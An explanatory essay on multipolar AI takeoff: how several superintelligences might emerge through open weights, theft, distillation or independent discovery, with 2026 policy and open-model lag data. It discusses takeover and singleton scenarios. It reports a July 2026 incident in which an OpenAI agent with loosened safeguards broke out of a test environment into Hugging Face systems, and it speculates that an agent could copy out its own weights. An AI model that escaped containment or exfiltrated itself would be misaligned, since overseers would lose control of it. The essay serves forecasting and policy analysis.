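# Multipolar takeoff: several superintelligences emerging at once from open or academic projects

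## What a multipolar takeoff is

A multipolar takeoff is a scenario in which several superintelligences appear at about the same time and none of them gains control over the rest. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Multipolar takeoff is usually contrasted with a unipolar outcome, in which one superintelligence, or one group holding it, dominates everyone else. In one version, the technology comes from universities or open-source communities, or a company releases it to them, so many groups have it at once. Forecasters have tended to overlook this version. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes AI 2027, a detailed and widely read forecast from 2025, for mentioning "open source" exactly once, as an aside.

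### Terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, describes two broad kinds. A hard takeoff, or intelligence explosion, is swift and breaks sharply with earlier history. A soft takeoff is slower and produces relatively stable machines without exponential cycles of self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established much of the vocabulary, classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, as quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's review on the blog Overcoming Bias.

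A decisive strategic advantage, also Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, adds the stricter requirement that the leading agent have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. Members of an online reading group debated a case that illustrates the difference in the comments to Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. One member thought it could have taken over the world by using them without scruple. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. If the reply is right, the United States had a large lead but did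 not meet Takahashi's requirement.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone has come to follow and that its followers can enforce. The term is therefore wider than "unipolar outcome". Ten superintelligences under a treaty that none of them could break would form a singleton, although none of them would be in charge alone.

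### The scenario in stages

In the open or academic version, events run roughly like this:

1. A capable design becomes widely available. A company publishes a model's trained parameters (its "open weights"), a university publishes the method, or somebody leaks or steals one or the other.
2. Many groups run the design and improve it. More and more of the improving is the work of the AI itself, in a self-improvement loop: AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. One group, the leader, reaches superintelligence first, and followers get there after a short lag.
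3. No group can dominate. The leader is ahead, but the followers catch up before it can turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, or they are strong enough together to resist it.
4. Competition lasts. The superintelligences trade, bargain, spy on each other and perhaps fight, for years or much longer.
5. One of them may eventually pull ahead after all. They may also merge, or place themselves under a common authority.

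In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander argued that much depends on the pace of stage 2, the climb from below human ability to above it. He was replying to OpenAI's founding promise to make its AI available to everyone. He granted that a slow climb would probably leave many roughly equal AIs. But handing out copies would achieve little after a sudden climb, because hardly any time would pass between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody "has" an AI in any meaningful sense.

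### How many is "several"?

If a laboratory publishes one model and ten thousand groups run it, it is not obvious whether the world then contains ten thousand superintelligences or one. Benjamin Hoffman's essay *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate so well that one can treat them as a single agent, so ten thousand copies with a common goal would count as one. Bostrom would similarly call a world a singleton if all its advanced individuals and cultures came to hold the same basic values.

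Identical parameters do not guarantee a common goal, though. Two copies of a model that serves whoever runs it can work for different operators, and a group that retrains its copy may change that copy's goals. Whether a takeoff is multipolar therefore depends on how many independent decision-makers there are, rather than how many programs are running.

Existing definitions of a multipolar takeoff differ slightly. Grace (2015), in *Event*, the announcement of a workshop on the subject, describes a society that still has many similarly influential agents. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, describes control over advanced AI being spread among several actors. The first definition is based on the number of agents and the second on the number of controllers, which are the same only while people control their AIs.

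The number of AIs also matters. Multipolar outcomes range from an oligopoly, with a handful of distinct AIs in a more or less stable balance, to a fully diluted world with an almost unlimited number of AIs, which might form an orderly market or might multiply until each has barely enough resources to keep running. Game theory applies directly to an oligopoly, because each AI knows its rivals and can respond to what a particular one does. In a diluted world hardly any single decision matters, and the outcome depends on prices and on which kinds of AI spread fastest, so the relevant tools are economics and evolutionary theory. Open publication favors dilution, but the cost of hardware limits it, because many more groups can download a large model than can afford to run it at scale.

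### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether a takeoff will be multipolar can mean asking at least three things: how many projects reach superintelligence, how many survive as independent powers, and for how long. The answer to one doesn't determine the others. Ten projects might reach superintelligence within a year, and one of them might then disable the other nine, producing a unipolar outcome. Or one project might get there alone, fail to stop others from following, and have five equals a decade later.

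The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call the question of how many superintelligences will shape the future the "polarity problem". Their draft, *The polarity problem*, is mostly about survival. It models a contest between power-seeking AIs that need not be superintelligent yet. It assumes that the survivors will eventually become superintelligent, so the contest could end before anyone has built a superintelligence.

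*Paths to singleton* argues that a multipolar situation can turn into a singleton, but that a singleton would almost certainly last, because it has both the motive and the means to suppress new rivals. If the chance of collapse into a singleton were a constant 1% a year, the chance of still having several powers would fall below 50% after about 69 years. A multipolar world lasts indefinitely only if that yearly chance shrinks towards zero. In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, in which case any multipolar period would be temporary, though possibly very long.

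### Where the idea came from

In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether AI growth would be local, inside one project, or spread over the whole economy. The posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a local jump. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, according to a passage from the debate quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions.

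His case rested largely on how hard it is for AIs with different designs to share what they learn. Two AIs that each see an apple form their own concepts of it, and from then on they are in effect thinking in different languages. Improvements to source code are also hard to share, because an AI can rewrite its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different design. So improvements, and the compounding gains from them, stay with the AI that made them.

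Hanson thought a project working alone would lose to the wider community. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team used its own computer tools to build better ones and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team seemed as likely as any to improve itself far beyond everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought it failed to pull ahead because effective tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users. He also listed factors that decide how far the winner of a technological contest finishes ahead. Unequal resources widen the gap, as do designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow it. The gap also narrows when competitors need inputs from each other, because the winner's gains then go partly to the rivals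 that supply it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He gave the most weight to cumulative advantage, which Hanson had listed, and to two factors of his own: how differently the competitors are designed, and how fast a competitor's output becomes its next input.

The exchange bears on a published superintelligence, though neither man was arguing about one. Publication is about as large a leak as possible, and it brings a shared standard. Yudkowsky also allowed an exception to his barrier for AIs of the same design whose makers had built them to trade knowledge, though he thought even identical programs would need a special language to do so. Groups that all start from one open model come close to this exception. More crudely, they can also copy a rival's improved parameters whole whenever the rival publishes them. The 2008 argument for local growth is therefore weaker against the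 open-source version than against a race between secretive laboratories. It still applies to a group that takes the published model and keeps its improvements to itself.

In Yudkowsky's summary, which he warned might be wrong, Hanson pictured a large population of specialised AIs growing richer and more capable together with their owners. This is the diluted world at a slower pace rather than a set of rival superintelligences, since no AI in it is better than a human across the board.

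Bostrom's book has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, but he thought a single winner more likely, mostly because he expected a fast or moderate takeoff. In his 2014 review, Hanson repeated the old objection that a small project can take over the world only if it innovates faster than everyone else combined, and he could not see how it would. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging one for himself. The comparison is fair for a project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, but weaker for one that already holds a large share.

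The question about universities dates from 26 January 2015, when AI Impacts, a research group, held an afternoon workshop with Hanson at a private house in Berkeley. The workshop led to AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which asks how predictions should change if academia were largely responsible for developing AI. It asks the same about industry and the military, and in each case proposes reviewing how projects in that world behave today and drawing inferences from that. A related item on software suggests looking at things like how far ahead the leading team tends to be, how often the lead changes hands, and how much a lead in one component produces a lead overall. Another asks whether a team that was years early with brain emulations (minds copied from human brains into software) would keep extreme influence afterwards. The list does not answer these questions. One guess,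 based on Hanson's factors, is that academic projects would stay close to one another in progress, because universities publish their results and share their methods.

### Where the paths divide

Takahashi's paper, which first appeared in Japanese in 2018, sorts the possible futures by what stops machine intelligence from advancing further. In the singleton scenario, nothing does, and one system improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage. In the multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but something outside the machines prevents one, such as a treaty that states sign because they fear self-improving AI. In the ecosystem scenario, AIs reach a technical ceiling before any of them can dominate, and they form a web of interdependent agents that nobody can switch off, much like the internet or the power grid. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to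 operate without human instructions.

An ecosystem of superintelligences would look just like the multipolar scenario from outside, and an observer living in either world might not know which one it was. Takahashi distinguishes the two only by whether one superintelligence could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, while Grace's definition would cover both.

Which of these futures occurs depends on six constraints: autonomy, the ability to improve one's own structure, the energy that computation uses, the time needed to replace hardware, relative advantage over other agents, and the limit that the speed of light puts on a mind spread over a large area. An aspiring singleton can either expand outwards by seizing most of the world's computing resources, which requires overcoming the constraints on relative advantage and distance, or expand inwards by repeatedly rebuilding its own hardware.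 If it expands inwards, its pace is limited by how long physical experiments take.

The constraint on relative advantage is the most interesting one for a close race. An agent must predict what its rivals will do in order to dominate them, and Takahashi argues that extra computing power generally improves prediction only logarithmically. If each further step of foresight needs ten times as much computation, an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power can predict only three steps further. This obstacle is real, but its size depends on the type of problem. Where the work grows only with the square of the problem's size, the same advantage lets the AI handle problems about 32 times as large, which might well be decisive.

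Takahashi also allows that an agent that gains a large temporary advantage by chance could make it permanent before the others catch up. He suggests that whether the outcome is a singleton or multipolar may depend on whether designers can limit an AI's tendency to acquire resources. Because his framework assumes from the start that inventions spread after a certain time and that imbalances of power even out, it describes the possible outcomes well but is poor evidence about which is likelier.

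### What the scenario needs

For the open or academic version to happen, a design close to the best that exists must become widely available, because a model several years behind the leader would not make its users rivals. Universities, volunteer projects or others who take up their work need enough hardware, data and skill to develop that design into a superintelligence. The leader's head start must not compound as its system improves itself. The first superintelligence must be unable or unwilling to stop the others. The competition must also last a long time, without a quick war or merger that leaves only one power.

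A multipolar outcome among a few companies or states wouldn't need the conditions about openness. The open version needs every condition, so it cannot be more probable than multipolar takeoff in general. Several conditions can be unlikely to all hold even when each one is likely. As an illustration, six conditions that each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, would all hold about 12% of the time. Wide release would make the later conditions more likely, because if thousands of groups have a model close to the best, the lag starts out short and the first superintelligence has thousands of potential rivals to stop instead of three.

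## How one advanced system could end up in many hands

A design close to the best could become widely available in five ways: researchers publish how the system works, its owner releases the weights, somebody steals or leaks them, a rival trains on the system's outputs, or another group develops the same design independently. These routes differ a good deal in how many groups get the design and how much work those groups still have to do.

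### Published research

A research paper gives readers an idea and sometimes code. To train their own system, they still need data, hardware and engineers, and they have to rediscover whatever the paper left out. This takes months at best. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, considers a company that knows how to copy a rival's new method on the day it appears. The company must still start a new training run, which might take three months, while the rival keeps advancing. Real companies are slower because they also have to find out which ideas work. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, although they can read everything that others publish.

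Secrecy blocks this route, but the job market has limited secrecy. Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI researchers prefer to work where they can publish, since papers build their reputation with future employers. A laboratory that wants the best young researchers therefore has a selfish reason to let them publish. That reason would probably weaken during a takeoff. If AI does most of the research, a laboratory has fewer human researchers whose careers depend on publishing, and it loses little by keeping its methods secret.

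### Why openness tightens the race

Bostrom's paper is mainly about what happens if AI laboratories are open, meaning that they release source code promptly and write freely about algorithms and ideas. Projects normally differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Projects then end up closer in capability, and more of them can run AI near the state of the art.

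A leader in such a tight race has little time to pause. Suppose a laboratory needs six months after finishing its AI to build and test a way of controlling it. If the nearest follower is three months behind, the laboratory loses its lead by doing this work. If enough competitors are near the front, at least one of them will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. The leader would also find it hard to adopt a safeguard that hurts performance, such as one that makes its AI run a hundred times slower.

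Bostrom expected openness to reduce the chance of a singleton and the chance that one developer keeps all the benefits of advanced AI. But he pointed out that when algorithms are free, power goes to whoever owns the hardware, mostly states and companies that are already rich. Advanced AI might therefore still end up in fairly few hands.

The other complication is that openness improves small projects' chances of winning, which could even reverse the result. In a closed race, each project has to make every discovery itself, so its chance of winning grows faster than its size. In an open race, where the winner only adds one last insight to a shared stock, the chance grows roughly in proportion to size. Suppose one project has 100 researchers and ten others have 10 each. If the chance of winning grows with the square of a project's size, the large project wins about 91% of the time. If it grows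 in simple proportion, the large project wins half the time, and one of the small ones wins the other half. If hardware is already plentiful and the last insight sets off a sudden jump in ability, openness could therefore allow a small group to take control of everything. Openness favors a multipolar outcome most clearly when progress depends on hardware and comes in many steps.

Recent evidence fits the first half of Bostrom's analysis. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that computing power is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that cleverness probably can't make up for having a tenth as much of it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. So sharing algorithms brings more projects close to the frontier without making them equal to the leaders.

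### Released weights

Releasing the weights goes further than openness in Bostrom's sense. The weights are the product of computing power and data that the developer has already used, so a recipient benefits from both without paying for either. The transfer is also quick. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is a one-terabyte file, which a gigabit connection can download in a little over two hours.

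Anyone who receives a copy of the system still needs hardware to run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of AI ability. The best model that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the top.

A typical release contains the weights, the code for running them and a license. The licenses have become looser. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that Alibaba limited some of its Qwen 2.5 models to research in 2024, but a year later let people use, modify and redistribute Qwen3 freely. Releases rarely include the training data or training code. Many people think a release should be called "open source" only if it includes both.

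Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which sets a widely used standard for open-source software. None included the "data recipe" the definition requires, which is roughly an account of what the training data contained and how the developer prepared it. Mozilla's report also mentions a full release that was not among the sixteen, from a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

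A recipient can run the model, or adjust it with further training, without the training recipe. Building a successor is harder because it often means training a new model from scratch, perhaps a larger one or one with a different design. The recipient has to collect a huge amount of suitable data and find out by experiment what to include and in what proportions. The weights help little with this. The recipient also can't fix a flaw that bad data caused in the original model by removing that data and training again.

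A recipient without the training recipe can still use the released model to write training data, or keep training the weights it already has. The second approach is common. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025, 63% of new modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were based on Chinese ones. A released superintelligence could also do much of the missing research itself, if its new owner had the hardware for the experiments. The missing recipe is therefore a serious obstacle with today's models, but would probably be a smaller one with a superintelligence.

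Developers cannot take back model weights once they release them, and even companies that campaign for open weights admit this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many others, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise holds that developers lose control on publication and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Anyone who wants to block this route altogether must act before publication, by persuading the developer or by law.

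### Theft and leaks

Someone who steals a system from a laboratory may get more than an open release contains, because the laboratory also holds training code, data and notes on failed experiments. The thief still lacks hardware and the unwritten knowledge of the people who built the system. The thief can start almost as quickly as someone who downloads an open model, but may have to hide the work.

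Theft is a real concern. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed ordinary espionage among the ways China acquires American AI, and expected the methods to escalate until they had substantial support from the Chinese state.

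Laboratories rely on their own security to prevent the theft of model weights, and AI is changing how hard that is. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards to test its hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This suggests that a more capable agent might copy its own weights out of a laboratory without a human thief. AI can also help defenders, and a laboratory with a superintelligence could use it to guard the weights. The best time for a theft may therefore be shortly before the system becomes superintelligent.

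If someone steals a superintelligence, how many groups gain access depends on what the thief does next. A state has strong reasons to keep the stolen system secret, which would leave two powers with it instead of one. The system becomes available to many groups only if a thief or an insider posts the weights online.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A group sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The group gets some of the stronger model's abilities, but not its weights or design. It needs access to the stronger model, a base model of its own, and enough hardware for training.

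Distilling a model, which means training another model on its outputs, can take surprisingly little data. Epoch AI reports that developers can distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the copies are weaker, especially the small ones. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%.

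Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a company get by with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It also cautions that distilled models may look better on popular tests than they are in general use, and that reasoning ability across many tasks seems to need large-scale training by trial and error, which a company has to do for itself.

Distillation has caused an open dispute between Washington and Beijing. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in violation of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies believe the Chinese government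 probably knew. They think distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and greatly shortens their development times. For instance, they say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) also complain that the advisory offers no evidence. The Foreign Ministry instead credited China's progress to "self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious'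 AI distillation* (2026).

The complaint about evidence is partly fair. The agencies name the models each company used and the skills it was after, but one of their lists includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and neither came out until later in 2025. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation as normal practice, which isn't the same as denying that Chinese companies distilled American models. They probably did so on a large scale, but how much it helped is less clear. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at cyberattacks, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), so even if the agencies are right about Fable 5, not all of its skills carried over.

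American companies are making distillation harder. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes new technical defenses that Anthropic announced in October. The surest defense is for a laboratory to keep its best model for itself or for selected customers, because a rival can't distill a superintelligence that it can't query.

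### Independent discovery

Other developers can benefit a lot from just knowing that a breakthrough is possible, even if they get almost nothing else from the laboratory that made it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know they can do it too and put their effort into the right problem. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed with their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training.

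These cases involved a public product that others could study. A laboratory might try to slow its rivals by withholding the product or saying little about its findings. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its first Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. By August, Nextgov/FCW reported, developers had regularly introduced newer models with similar abilities. Withholding Mythos Preview seems to have delayed rivals by a few months at most.

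A laboratory that announces a result can keep the method secret to make the result harder to copy, but every other laboratory will then know that the result is possible.

Independent discovery is therefore very hard to block, but few groups can manage it because each has to do nearly all of the work itself. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances have come from the organizations with the most computing power. On its own, this route would more likely lead to a handful of superintelligences than to thousands.

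### What governments allow

Releasing the weights spreads a working system further and faster than the other four routes, so the law on open weights matters most. According to Mozilla's report, Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in summer 2026. Public statements by officials and companies mostly support this account, but the debate was largely about Chinese models and isn't over.

In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled that policymakers had been debating a ban on open weights a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He opposed restricting them. The issue returned in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a cheap and capable Chinese open model, succeeded. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing, which would discourage American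 companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. The companies' open letter dates from the same week. Kratsios publicly defended open models and ordinary distillation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", Axios reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to use sanctions and the Entity List, a blacklist that cuts foreign companies off from American business unless the government grants a license. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not used the Entity List in this way.

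The administration has also left open models out of its new safety testing. An executive order from June 2026 lets government agencies test powerful models for hacking ability for up to 30 days before wider release, if the developer agrees. On 4 August the White House told developers that the program would not cover open weights. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the same day that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Tech Brew suggests that the White House likely exempted open weights because users can strip the safeguards from an open model, which makes reviewing them rather pointless, and because the government wants American companies to build more open models. Officials told companies that they might still extend the program to open weights, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

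A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But a Senate draft from the same month would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open weights.

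Opponents of restrictions have a practical argument and a legal one. Brookings, a think tank, argues that a ban on Chinese open models would invite retaliation from other countries and reduce the incentive to innovate. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. If courts ruled that they do, a law requiring a license to publish them would be much harder to defend.

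The US government's treatment of the strongest closed models is a better guide than any of this to how a government would treat an open superintelligence. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department required export licenses for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Chen and Li describe the restriction as temporary. Still, a government that won't let foreign customers use a model without a license would be unlikely to let the developer post the weights online, where anyone abroad could download them. American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories, though. China's government has given open models substantial support, but Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that this will continue.

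### Would anyone release a superintelligence?

Companies often give things away for commercial reasons. Bostrom's example is a software firm that makes its program free to sell more consulting. A chip maker or cloud company similarly gains when more people run AI models, whoever made them, and many such companies signed the open letter. A company that is behind can also use a release to win users and attention. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at Chinese laboratories see releasing models as a way to gain credibility, and that the success of open models put pressure on other developers to release theirs. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, gave in to that pressure in June 2025.

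Releasing weights is generally much more attractive to developers trying to catch up than to those with something exclusive to sell. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, but the four highest-scoring models in Mozilla's ranking of 1 September 2026 were all closed, while the next four were all open or had a promise of open weights. Companies also change their policies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has also shown signs of moving toward closed releases.

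A superintelligence would make this difference far larger. Its owner could use it to do research, run businesses or design weapons, and publishing it would give competitors the same abilities. A state that published one would also hand it to its enemies and give up any chance of a decisive strategic advantage. The White House likes open models partly because they could become global standards, but a superintelligence is worth too much to publish for that reason. The system might also be misaligned, or somebody might use it for a catastrophic attack, and the owner couldn't recall it once it was published. Anthropic was already unwilling to release Mythos Preview because of a much smaller danger.

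People who argue for releasing advanced AI fear concentrated power. When OpenAI was founded, Elon Musk argued that the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have it alone. An employee or a public consortium might still release a system for this reason. A state that had fallen behind might also publish its own system, or a stolen one, to stop the leader from having a monopoly.

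Only one group would have to release its superintelligence for it to spread. If ten groups each had one, and each had an independent 10% chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be about 65%. The real figure could be much lower, because the groups would share many of the same fears and their governments might stop them. The leader could also use its head start to prevent a release. Still, a deliberate release looks unlikely from the leader and much more plausible from a follower. Whether a follower's release would be enough to produce a multipolar takeoff depends on how far behind the follower is.

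## How far open models trail the best closed ones

In 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by one to ten months. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the lag. Anyone who downloads a trailing developer's model is at least as far behind the leader as that developer was on the day of the release.

### Measuring a lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) and find when a closed model first reached it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several score thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 was the first open model to pass the same thresholds, on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was about 4.3 months.

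A single benchmark covers only a few skills, and it becomes useless for comparisons once most models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that also works for grading exams. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the idea. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and the expected score is roughly

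1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the score. Epoch AI picks the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict all the scores it has, so it can compare two models even if they were run on different benchmarks.

Because these ratings are uncertain, Epoch AI's researchers recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the scores for their May 2026 study. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, because a model that is probably still behind can pass. Under it, open models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average lag was six months when the open model's rating had to be strictly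 higher.

All these figures measure a backward-looking lag, the time since the best closed model was only as good as the best open model is now. The forward-looking lag, the time open models will need to match today's best closed model, can be quite different if the two sides improve at different rates. Suppose the gap is 8 ECI points and the leader has been gaining 2 points a month. The backward-looking lag is then four months. But if the follower gains only 1.15 points a month, about what scaling01 estimates for the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it will need seven months to reach the leader's current score.

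The forward-looking lag can only be forecast, but it matters more for a multipolar takeoff because the scenario depends on how long after the first superintelligence the next one arrives.

### General ability

Epoch AI first published an average lag on this index in October 2025. It found that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). At times there was no gap. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

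The four-month figure from May 2026 corresponds to 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had also changed how it calculated the average.

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models took longest to beat GPT-4, from March 2023 until May 2024. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open, yet this lag is twice as long as the one for open models, partly because Llama, an American model, counts as open but not as Chinese. The rule for catching up was also stricter, because a Chinese model had to come within one point of the American one, however uncertain the ratings were.

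The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much as the choice of rule. A 2026 comparison used nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open model did. This gave about 110 usable lags. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. In both groups the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

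The difference probably exists because developers of open models train harder for the public tests. The private figure may be somewhat too high, though. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some closed developers may also have had access to parts of the private tests.

The lag falls in between on a more obscure test, which few developers are likely to have trained for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a lag of roughly seven months on a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture from photos.

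### Length of tasks

Another approach is to compare the length of the tasks that models can handle. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead means the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6, the best open model can handle tasks of just under seven hours.

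The ratio depends heavily on the doubling time. For software tasks, scaling01 estimates a doubling time of about four months, and at that rate the same lag would mean the leader handles tasks 2.1 times as long.

Mozilla's fit also shows open models improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But scaling01's trend lines for American and Chinese models on ECI never meet. The two extrapolations can't both be right, and both assume that recent trends will continue.

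### Cyberattacks

Governments have measured the lag most carefully for hacking, where they worry about open models most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks. In one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

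The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. The longer lag on long attacks is still relevant here because building a better AI is also a long project with many steps. An open model that keeps up on short tasks may therefore help a follower less than one would expect from its scores.

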